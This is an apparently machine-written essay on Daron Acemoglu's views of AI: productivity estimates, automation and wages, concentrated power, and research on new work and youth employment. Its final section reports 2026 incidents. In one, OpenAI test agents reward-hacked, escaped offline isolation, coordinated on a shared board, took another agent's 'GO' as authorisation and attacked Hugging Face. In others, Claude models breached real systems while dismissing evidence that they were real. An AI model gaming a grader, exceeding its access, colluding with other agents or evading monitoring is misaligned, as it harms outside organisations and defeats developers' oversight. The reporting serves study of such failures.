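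If the gain turned out to be small over the whole decade, that would be much better evidence than a forecast. It would show that no superintelligence had transformed the economy by 2034, but not what would happen in 2040 or whether people could control a superintelligence when it came. Slow adoption would help in one respect, because people can more easily switch off a system that few hospitals and banks depend on.

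Acemoglu's estimate also affects how much people would expect to lose by restricting AI. If he is right, giving up everything AI would add in ten years would leave GDP about 1.5 percent lower than otherwise. The prohibition on superintelligence that he endorsed in 2025 would reduce GDP by much less, because the gains he forecasts come from ordinary tools that it would still allow. Someone who expects AI to double the economy would expect to lose far more from a ban. A low estimate of the benefits can therefore be a reason to support Tegmark's campaign, even for someone who thinks the danger is small.

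## The direction of technology and the concentration of power

Acemoglu expects little from AI partly because he thinks companies are building the wrong kind. They mostly want machines that do what workers already do, while he would prefer machines that make workers more capable. He and Johnson set out the history behind this view in *Power and Progress* (2023), which covers a thousand years of technological change. The book is mainly about the direction of technology, meaning what people choose to build it to do, rather than how fast it advances.

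Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself. Wages tend to rise when a technology gives workers new tasks or makes them more useful, and can fall when it only replaces workers. The outcome depends on the vision and power of the people who direct the technology. A few firms now direct AI, and Acemoglu and Johnson expect those firms to keep choosing automation unless others gain enough power to make them change course.

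### Why higher productivity may not raise wages

The book calls the belief that higher productivity always raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". The belief has a reasonable basis, since firms can profit by hiring more workers when workers produce more, and competition for staff raises pay. But firms decide whether to hire based on what one extra worker would add, and a machine can reduce that even while output per worker rises.

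Suppose 100 people in a warehouse pack 10,000 parcels a day, and the owner installs robots that let ten people handle the same number. Output per worker rises from 100 parcels a day to 1,000. An eleventh person would have almost nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one. If the owner had instead bought a tool that let each person pack 200 parcels a day, every packer would be worth twice as much to the firm, as long as customers wanted the extra parcels.

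One of the book's main cases is the British cotton industry. Spinning machines came first, and their cheap yarn created more work for handloom weavers. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and in the following decades factories wove cloth with improved versions. Acemoglu and Johnson studied the handloom weavers again in a 2024 paper. According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), they found that these weavers' inflation-adjusted wages fell by at least 25 percent and that they could not move into growing industries.

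The rest of the country did only slightly better than the weavers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement to new kinds of work, such as railway jobs, and to trade unions and wider voting rights, which helped workers claim a share of the gains.

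The weavers are good evidence that a technology can enrich a country while ruining the people it replaces. The national figures are harder to interpret, because war with France for much of the period before 1815 and rapid population growth also held down British wages. The weavers' grandchildren were much better off, but these gains came too late for the weavers themselves and only after workers had gained political rights.

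The economist David Ricardo at first shared the usual view that new machines would create enough jobs to replace those they destroyed. He changed his mind, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* that called the replacement of workers by machines "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". His disciple John Ramsay McCulloch complained that this encouraged the movements against machinery. According to Jacobin, Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo learned what was happening in the cotton industry after he entered Parliament.

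### So-so automation

Acemoglu and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Self-service checkouts are a standard example.

Suppose a supermarket employs ten cashiers, who cost it $200 an hour in total, and machines can do the same job for $189. The manager installs the machines, so the ten cashiers lose their jobs and the supermarket saves $11 an hour. If it passes the whole saving on to its customers, they can spend that $11 elsewhere, which would pay for about half a job at a cashier's wage.

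If the machines had cost only $40 an hour, the same ten cashiers would have lost their jobs, but customers would have had an extra $160 to spend, enough to pay for eight jobs. A machine that saves little money is therefore worse for workers than one that saves a lot, as long as the better machine leaves other work for them to do. This is why Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity does not reassure him about jobs. If AI can replace people but saves little money, the economy will create few new jobs to replace those lost.

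### What industrial robots did to local jobs

The best-known evidence for this worry is *Robots and Jobs*, which Acemoglu and Restrepo circulated in 2017 and published in 2020. They studied data from 1990 to 2007 on 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each American zone's exposure to robots by combining its earlier mix of industries with how quickly robots had spread through each industry in several European countries. Simply comparing places with many robots to places with few could have misled them, because a struggling factory might buy robots to save money, and the robots would then seem to have caused its existing troubles. The spread of robots through European car factories reflects what robots had become able to do and has little to do with whether a particular plant in Michigan was already in trouble. Detroit and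 Lansing, both centres of car manufacturing, were among the most exposed zones.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, compared with less exposed zones. The estimated national effects were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, because other places gained from cheaper goods.

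The United States gained roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the national damage was modest, though it was severe in places that made cars. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they also depend on a model of how zones trade with one another.

The economics blogger Noah Smith calls the study an outlier and has listed other papers that reached the opposite conclusion. He also thinks it conflicts with a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, because automation lowers wages in the study but raises them in the 2026 paper. That paper found that American areas with lower birth rates later had faster wage growth, and attributed this to a shortage of young workers that had encouraged labour-saving technology.

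Both results can be true. If the supermarket's cashiers retire and nobody applies to replace them, the machines take no one's job and the shop stays open. But then automation has no fixed effect on wages, so Acemoglu cannot use the robot study to predict what AI will do in every industry. Smith is also unconvinced by the newer paper, partly because its cross-country result loses statistical significance once the economists allow for differences in education, urbanisation and region.

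### Firms too rich to regulate

In his July 2026 essay, Acemoglu gives four reasons why the industry prefers automation. The largest companies already make their money from software and advertising, and their market dominance makes it hard for newcomers with other ideas to enter. Their leaders are also ideologically attached to superhuman machines and AGI, and they underrate what ordinary workers can do. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative quotes him calling the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". According to Social Europe's *Daron Acemoglu*, he also criticised Pope Leo XIV, who had called AI a threat to human dignity, for not questioning an industry designed to automate human tasks.

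The political part of the argument begins with the ability of this technology's owners to monitor people and choose what to show them. Software that measures a warehouse worker's pace minute by minute gives her employer more power over her, and a government can use similar tools to find and follow its critics. *Power and Progress* discusses China's digital surveillance and censorship at length. For democracies, Acemoglu and Johnson worry more about companies that sell advertising. Such a company earns more the longer people stay on its site, so it has a reason to show them whatever keeps them there, including lies that make them angry.

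Wealth then makes the companies harder to regulate. In *Economist Daron Acemoğlu*, a January 2024 Table.Media interview, he said that the European Union found it easier to regulate technology firms because nearly all of them were American. American politicians, unlike European ones, had to worry about "killing the goose that lays the golden eggs" because Silicon Valley contributes so much to their economy.

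When people say that a model is misaligned with human goals, Acemoglu asks which humans they mean, since the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers and of people in poor countries. A model that did exactly what its owner wanted could still be bad for everyone else. Solving the technical problem that worries Tegmark would not solve this one, and might make it worse by giving the owner a more reliable tool.

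### Experts or democratic institutions

In early October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of daily questions about AI on Twitter. The economist Joshua Gans reprinted them with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). One question was whether experts or the public should decide AI's direction. Acemoglu observed that people who expect AI to transform every part of life often want to leave it to specialists, perhaps including some regulators. He found these views hard to reconcile. If something will shape the future of a democratic society, he wrote, "then its direction is for democratic institutions to decide".

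Acemoglu listed four arguments on the other side: polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making; most citizens do not understand AI well enough to contribute; competition between laboratories, and perhaps between the United States and China, might be enough to push AI in a good direction; and today's AI leaders might be ethical enough to trust within that competition. He found much of this unconvincing. He replied that people can overcome polarisation, and that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

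The appeal to competition has looked particularly weak since 2026, when employees of the leading laboratories asked for government help because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The argument from complexity is better, but it conflates two decisions. Voters cannot judge whether a training method is safe, but they can judge whether they want software to replace their children's teachers, and an expert in neural networks has no special authority on that question. Weizenbaum made a similar distinction fifty years earlier.

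The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Acemoglu signed, calls for both scientific consensus and strong public support before superintelligence is developed. But democratic control would not guarantee the outcome Acemoglu wants, because voters may prefer cheap automated services, especially if the jobs at risk are not their own.

Acemoglu wants to confine AI agents to safe settings because he fears that their training has made them unreliable. Gans, who also worries about concentrated power, replies that such limits would put experimentation "in the hands of the few", and that society can learn to manage AI's faults as it has learned to manage people's. He admits he is biased, since the limits would probably hurt his own AI start-up. Society can learn this way only from mistakes it can recover from. But his objection about power is serious for anybody who wants both strict safety rules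 and less concentrated power, because a large company can afford permits and inspections that a small one cannot.

### What Acemoglu told Der Spiegel

In August 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that giving in to fear was the worst response to AI. By October he had told the German magazine Der Spiegel that the prospect of mass unemployment kept him awake at night, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026).

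He said that the big technology companies ultimately want a superintelligence that can do everything better than any human, so that they can spend far less on staff. If they even came close, he said, the labour market would disappear, and only a few groups such as craftspeople, specialised engineers and entrepreneurs would still have work. He expected widespread unemployment to lead to political collapse, and said that liberal democracy would not survive if AI continued to develop this way. He also called Silicon Valley an anti-democratic force.

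RT opened its report with an unqualified prediction that AI's current course will destroy the labour market within ten years. The Russian news site Klops quoted a more careful version, in which the threat will not appear today or tomorrow but may arise in the next ten years if the industry gets close to superintelligence.

The condition matters because Acemoglu also forecasts that AI will replace less than 5 percent of work in the same ten years. The two statements are compatible if he thinks superintelligence is unlikely in that time but too serious to ignore.

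Acemoglu dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines with a will of their own would wipe out humanity within months. He thinks the real danger is that most people will lose their prosperity. He and Tegmark now both warn about superintelligence, but for different reasons. He does not dismiss Tegmark's fear altogether. In Calcalist's *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, he included "the loss of control over artificial intelligence" among the dangers posed by President Trump that he thinks almost everyone underestimates.

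### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use the term "pro-worker AI" for systems that help people do their jobs better and give them new skills and expertise. In his July essay, Acemoglu traces the idea to J.C.R. Licklider, a computing pioneer who hoped in 1960 that people and computers would think together in ways neither could alone. One of Acemoglu's examples is a tool that predicts which parts of a lesson a pupil will find difficult, so the teacher can prepare.

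The three economists published a programme for this kind of AI in 2023 and a longer one in February 2026. A Project Syndicate article, reprinted by the Dhaka Courier, summarises both. The later programme adds stronger enforcement of competition law and intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise. Acemoglu's essay adds a tax on digital advertising, markets for high-quality data and public subsidies for demonstration projects.

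| Proposal | Intended effect | Must officials judge which AI helps workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax labour and capital equally | Ends a tax advantage for replacing staff | No |
| Tax digital advertising | Weakens the dominant companies and their current business model | No |
| Enforce competition law | Lets in companies with different ideas | No |
| Limit workplace surveillance | Reduces employers' power over staff | No |
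| Create markets for data | Pays experts to produce the data that specialised tools need | Partly |
| Protect workers' expertise | Stops firms from freely using it to train replacements | Partly |
| Fund demonstrations | Shows businesses that pro-worker tools can succeed | Yes |
| Steer AI in schools and health care | Uses public services to create demand for such tools | Yes |

The supermarket shows how taxes can produce so-so automation. Suppose the cashiers cost $200 an hour, including $40 in tax, and the machines cost $189, including $9 in tax. Before tax, the cashiers cost $160 and the machines cost $180. The manager saves $11 an hour by choosing the machines, but the economy spends $20 more on the same work. If the government taxed both at 15 percent, the cashiers would cost $184 and the machines $207, and the manager would keep the cashiers. With equal tax rates, the manager would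 still replace the cashiers if the machines cost less before tax.

### Choosing inventions in advance

A common objection to steering technology is that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will help workers. The history of the cotton industry supports this objection. Spinning machines put hand spinners out of work but created a great deal of work for weavers, and an official trying to protect textile workers might well have banned the machines.

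Even a finished product can be hard to classify as pro-worker or not. A tool that helps a teacher prepare for difficult lessons might also lead a head teacher to give her twice as many pupils and dismiss her colleague. The effect on workers depends on who decides how the school uses the tool, so the proposals that give workers a voice in their workplaces may matter more than attempts to pick good software.

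The objection applies to some remedies more than others. A government needs no special foresight to stop taxing people more heavily than machines, or to break up a monopoly. It does need some to choose which demonstrations to fund, but governments already face this problem when they fund medical research, and few people conclude that they should stop. Private companies cannot foresee the effects of their inventions either, and they have much less reason than governments to care about the effects on other firms' workers.

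Gans had already criticised the book in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* He thought its subject was one of the most important facing the world and hoped the book would make economists pay more attention to it, but he argued that its view of AI was wrong.

### The Economist's attack and the replies

On 17 August 2026 The Economist published an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". According to the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, the magazine attacked his research on institutions as empirically shoddy and theoretically imprecise, and then attacked his work on AI. It considered his view of AI too pessimistic and his proposals too vague. An unnamed economist complained that Acemoglu used his models to support populist policies that had already failed. Acemoglu answered in a letter that The Economist published on 21 August, and set out his policies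 in Nature the same day.

Acemoglu's defenders mostly discussed The Economist's motives. The article in the Dhaka Courier accused the magazine of trying to weaken a leading critic of the AI companies, and pointed out that the chief executive of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on Meta's board. Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, argued that the dispute is really about who directs innovation and who gains from it. They are probably right that the argument is about more than econometrics, but the magazine's motives and ownership have no bearing on whether its criticisms are correct or whether robots lower wages.

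The Economist quoted an old tweet by Smith without contacting him. He responded that most of the magazine's criticisms were justified but did not discredit Acemoglu, because almost any leading economist's work contains shaky results and doubtful assumptions. Much of the dispute also has little to do with AI. Acemoglu could be wrong about how colonial institutions affected prosperity and still be right that American taxes favour machines.

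The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because Jacobin, a socialist magazine that defended him, also called his proposals too vague. The criticism is unfair to equal taxation, which a legislature could enact next year, but fair to pro-worker AI as a category, since a company could apply that label to almost any product that still needed a human user.

### Could concentrated power be an existential catastrophe?

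An existential catastrophe would have to be permanent and worldwide. A country in which a few firms own the important machines and buy political influence would be a bad place to live, but its people might eventually reform it, as British workers reformed theirs in the nineteenth century.

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused to shoot, workers went on strike or a foreign army arrived. Advanced AI could remove several of these threats. A ruler with automated factories and loyal robot police would not need to fear strikes or soldiers who refused to shoot. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in earlier work that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. Elites who neither needed workers nor feared them would have much less reason to share power. If AI ended the labour market, people could therefore lose their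 political influence as well as their wages.

A permanent worldwide tyranny is much less likely than an ordinary national one, because foreign rivals would remain unless one government or company became dominant everywhere, or all the world's rulers used the same methods and left one another alone. A worldwide tyranny would also require machines far more capable than those of 2026, especially in the physical world. Brooks's doubts about robots apply to a dictator's robot army as well as to a rogue AI's.

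Tegmark warns of machines that escape human control, but a catastrophic concentration of power would require machines that reliably obey their owners. Research that makes AI easier to control therefore reduces the first danger and may increase the second, unless someone also constrains the owners. Similarly, allowing only a few supervised laboratories to build the strongest systems would make an escape easier to prevent, but it would create the privileged group that Dean Ball feared.

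Releasing models for anyone to use has the opposite drawback, because no government can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. The economist Tyler Cowen and Acemoglu discussed whether open-source models undercut the worry about centralisation in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (July 2026). Free models make it harder for one company to control access to AI. They do less to spread the ownership of data centres, and a company with a million processors can run the same model on a far larger scale than a person with a laptop.

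## Gradual automation and the creation of new work

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages depend on whether a technology creates new tasks for workers as well as taking over old ones. Their colleague David Autor has tried to measure both effects. New work means new kinds of jobs that require new expertise. Wiener left it out of his 1949 forecast, and it helps explain why mass unemployment never came. Whether new work can also help prevent mass unemployment from AI depends on people remaining better than machines at some tasks.

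### Counting job titles that were missing in 1940

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and census staff match each description to an index of roughly 35,000 job titles. When staff keep finding a title that is not in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to identify the additions. They excluded titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. The new titles include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010.

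They estimated that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

This estimate is rough. The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the economists assumed that workers were spread evenly across titles. If 120 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 60 percent of its workers as doing new work. When they checked this method against the original 1940 census forms, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally. Some new titles also describe older work. Restaurants had sommeliers long before 2010, though too few to be listed in the index, and a solar electrician is a type of electrician. It would therefore be too strong to say that 60 percent of workers have jobs that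 nobody did in 1940.

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues matched American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 to occupations. They used software that represents words as points in space, with related words close together, to compare each patent's text with two descriptions of each occupation. The first was the occupation's list of job titles, which indicates what it produces. A close match with the job titles suggested that the invention extended the occupation's work. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. The second description listed the tasks workers do, and a close match with it suggested that the invention could replace those workers. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched laundry workers.

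Occupations often received many inventions of both types at once. New job titles appeared and employment grew where inventions extended the work, while employment shrank and no extra titles appeared where they replaced tasks. The economists found the same pattern when they used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were just attracting inventors. These results support the distinction between extending work and replacing tasks that underlies the pro-worker AI Autor promotes with Acemoglu and Johnson.

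The balance became worse for many workers after 1980. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid work in factories and offices. After 1980 it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services. People with degrees who would once have found new middle-paid jobs moved into the professions, while most of those without degrees got new jobs in personal care and health services. Automation also seems to have reduced the demand for labour more strongly after 1980, with no matching increase in the benefit from inventions that extend work. Autor and colleagues warn, however, that their measures are too crude to settle this.

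### Two clerks and the same computer

The number of tasks that machines take over is not enough to predict which workers will lose out. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over many routine tasks in both occupations, but the tasks left over were very different. A simple task model would ignore this difference and predict similar effects on both.

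| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly the harder ones, such as checking prices against a rule |
| Main tasks left | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
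| Average hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks whose software does the basic bookkeeping spend most of the day on problems that need training. Fewer people can do that work, and those who can are worth more to employers, so pay rose by 39 percent while employment fell by almost a third. For inventory clerks, software removed the tasks that had kept other people out of the job. Almost anyone can do the work that remained, such as counting boxes, so many more people could apply, and pay fell by 13 percent while employment nearly tripled.

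Other things changed over those 38 years, and the growth of large warehouses might also explain why there are more inventory clerks. But more demand for clerks would normally have raised their pay, and it fell. The evidence on accounting clerks is harder to interpret. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may have needed fewer of them once each could do more. And if the least skilled clerks left first, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

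The economists compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored the expertise each task required from the words used to describe it, on the principle that specialised work is described in uncommon, field-specific words. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost their easy tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost their expert tasks tended to do the reverse.

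The same AI model could therefore help one profession and hurt another. MIT lecture slides (2026) give the example of a job that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. Output per worker rises whichever tasks are automated, but wages rise only if those tasks were the easy ones. The economists Autor and Thompson add in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that a technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening other work to more people.

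### When a machine is too expensive for a bakery

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how often a machine would be cheaper than a worker for computer vision tasks such as inspecting products and reading medical scans.

They imagine a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera that did this perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. The researchers estimate that a typical vision system would cost $1.77 million to engineer and about $243,000 a year to maintain, not counting data and computing. Even the cheapest system they considered costs $165,000 to set up and $123,000 a year to maintain, so it would cost the bakery less to have its bakers keep checking the ingredients.

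Svanberg and her colleagues did this calculation for 414 visual tasks across American businesses. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker had to be, estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years, and compared that cost with the pay the system would replace. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for all these tasks, a figure Acemoglu used in his productivity estimate. Most firms are too small for the savings to cover the cost of a system. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

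Costs have since fallen much faster than the researchers assumed. In their fastest scenario, the cost of a system halved every year, and half of the visual work became worth automating by 2026. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20 percent a year, automating visual tasks would take decades to make economic sense for firms. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold, or 92 percent, a year.

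Epoch's 92 percent figure does not belong in the 2024 model because it concerns the cost of using an AI model, and Svanberg and colleagues already assumed that computing was cheap, at 34 cents an hour for a suitable processor. Most of the bakery's costs were for engineers. When the researchers assumed free data and computing and only a small engineering team, the share worth automating rose only to 49 percent.

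General models could make a bigger difference, because firms may not need to build a system at all. A baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot about it, and millions of other customers share the cost of developing that chatbot. The 2024 study estimated that 88 percent of the pay for visual tasks would be worth automating if one system could do each task for the whole country. It described this as unlikely to happen soon, because firms keep their data to themselves and are slow to change suppliers, but it predicted that language models would transfer between firms more easily than vision models. AI also writes much more software than it did in 2024, which should lower engineering costs. The 23 percent figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of what would be worth automating today, especially in office work, but the price of a chatbot is not enough information to calculate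 a new figure.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same MIT group, includes the option of automating only part of a task. It estimates that firms building their own systems would find about 11 percent of visual work worth automating, mostly by having AI do part of a task and a person do the rest. The earlier study used different methods, so its higher estimate does not mean that automation has become less attractive. Improving accuracy becomes very expensive near perfection, so a firm may do best to settle for less and pay someone to handle the difficult cases.

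Li and colleagues conclude that such partnerships are often the long-run result, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That conclusion seems to hold only while each firm has to pay for its own machine. If one system served the entire economy, they estimate that 99.6 percent of the visual work would be worth automating, nearly all of it completely. But visual work is a small part of the economy, and even in this extreme case the savings would be less than 4 percent of all pay.

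### Crashing waves and rising tides

People would have more time to adapt if AI improved gradually at all tasks than if it suddenly mastered whole groups of them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call the sudden pattern a crashing wave and the gradual one a rising tide. They gave 41 language models written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs, and asked people with experience of each job to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without changes.

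Across all the models, 60 percent of answers reached that standard, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70 percent. Success rates rose by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most types of job. Models were only about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task ten times as long. If the trend continues, models will succeed at 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. The researchers regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

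METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had found a pattern closer to a crashing wave. In its tests, mostly of programming and research, success rates fell about four times as steeply with task length as in Mertens and colleagues' results, so each new model suddenly made tasks of a certain length possible. Mertens and colleagues show that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in their own estimates of task length are likely to explain the difference. They suspect that the type of task matters more, since METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer.

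How the answers were marked may also matter, because a person reading a memo may miss a mistake, while one wrong step can break a program. Brooks's complaint that language models produce what "sounds like an answer" applies here. The MIT tasks also came with all the necessary information and asked for no more than 700 words, so a model never had to find a missing file or persuade a colleague to reply. The rising tide finding is good evidence about written work that someone can assign in a single message, but it is weaker evidence about whole jobs and does not cover the models of 2026.

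Even if AI improves steadily, jobs may disappear suddenly. Suppose a reliable clerk costs a firm $12 per claim, while an AI costs almost nothing to run but each claim it gets wrong costs $100. At a 30 percent failure rate, the AI costs the firm $30 per claim. At 15 percent it costs $15, which is still more than the clerk, but at 10 percent it costs $10 and becomes the cheaper option. The MIT estimate is that failure rates halve every two to three years, so the firm might see steady progress for several years, change nothing, and then replace all its clerks at once. It could soften the change by having some of them check the AI's work, as in Li's model.

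If models are improving at easy and hard written tasks together, workers whose tasks are at risk may gain only a few years of protection by moving to harder ones, as they are often advised to do. Work that is physical or depends on dealing with people would offer more protection.

### The young people who were not hired

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, payroll records should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. For example, if employment in the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, employment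 in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The November 2025 version of the study reported a relative decline of 16 percent, and the economists say the gap has widened steadily since. The decline comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated where people use AI mainly to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

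This looks like what happened to accounting clerks. AI may be taking the easy tasks that firms used to give beginners and leaving the ones that need experience. But the expertise model also predicts higher pay for the workers who remain, and base pay has hardly responded. If this explanation is right, firms that stop hiring beginners may run short of experienced staff later, because beginners become experts partly by doing the easy tasks. The model does not cover this problem.

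AI may be only one cause of the gap, or not a cause at all. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computing jobs, or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the gap also began to appear before generative AI. The economists call their results early indicators, not proof of an effect.

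Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in a government survey that AI had hurt recent graduates' employment. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job made no significant difference.

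Both studies can be right. A graduate who works in a café because she cannot get a programming job has suffered a real loss, but she is missing from the exposed occupation without being counted in the unemployment rate. Together the studies suggest that AI may be changing where some young people start their careers, but they rule out that it had caused mass unemployment by mid-2026.

### If people are no longer better at anything

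New work has historically depended on two facts that are easy to confuse. People wanted new things as they got richer or technology improved, and a person was usually the best or cheapest way to provide them. A machine that sorted letters could not become a mental-health counselor, so the counselor's job went to a human.

With superintelligence, people might still want thousands of new services, but machines would do the new jobs from the first day. Autor and colleagues accept that automation may well create new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure these because the census records only the work people do. Their 60 percent figure therefore covers the new work people found while machines were narrow, and it cannot tell us how much they would find if machines were more general.

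Economists' standard reply is that people can still be useful even if machines are better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it gives her more time to practice law. In the same way, people could do the work for which no machine time was available. This is a good reason to expect that some work would remain, but it doesn't show how much that work would pay. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour to run and does an hour of human work in six minutes. If firms can get as many machines as they like, none of them will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for that work. Wages could stay higher only if computing power or electricity were scarce enough to make machine time expensive.

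Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. Few people would pay to watch robots play football, and Weizenbaum thought a defendant was owed a human judge. Brooks's doubts about robot hands suggest manual work might last longer than office work. Neither argument gives much reason to expect enough well-paid jobs for everybody, and the second would no longer hold once somebody built good robots.

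Autor's answer holds only if people still do the tasks that machines leave behind. He and Thompson state this as a key assumption, and both of their predictions depend on it. If machines took over one expert task after another until few were left, their model implies that most people would end up like the inventory clerks, doing work that almost anyone could do, for less money. Once machines could do the remaining tasks as well, the model would no longer apply.

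Autor's research is therefore strong evidence against the view that automating many tasks must destroy most jobs. But it does not rebut Acemoglu's warning to Der Spiegel that the labour market would disappear if companies came close to a superintelligence, because the assumption would no longer hold in that case.

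## Two readings of the 2026 incidents: superintelligence or distorted intelligence

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had told them to. Tegmark and Acemoglu both think the break-in shows companies are building AI badly. Tegmark sees it as a glimpse of the new species he warns about, while Acemoglu sees software that its makers trained to optimize the wrong metrics.

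### What the agents were after

Each task in the test required an agent to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks and instead searched for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, where they looked for data connected with the test.

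OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they reached the internet and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to a review by METR reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Months earlier, OpenAI agents had shared answers to another test on a German wiki, and had made backup copies when a moderator kept deleting their posts, according to Techzine's *AI model development needs a security fix, but how?*

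Much of the work was pointless because most agents already had the hidden text. But some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found the text, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

OpenAI identified four causes in the models' behaviour. The agents engaged in reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend), persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

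OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that today's models could cause a loss of control. It also found serious faults in its own precautions. Its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning, which was not running during these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a test designed after the incident, putting a model in the normal ChatGPT set-up could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

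Anthropic found four incidents of its own in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. It later decided that this description was too generous. In its revised view, Claude had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued its task recklessly.

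The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A separate internal model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

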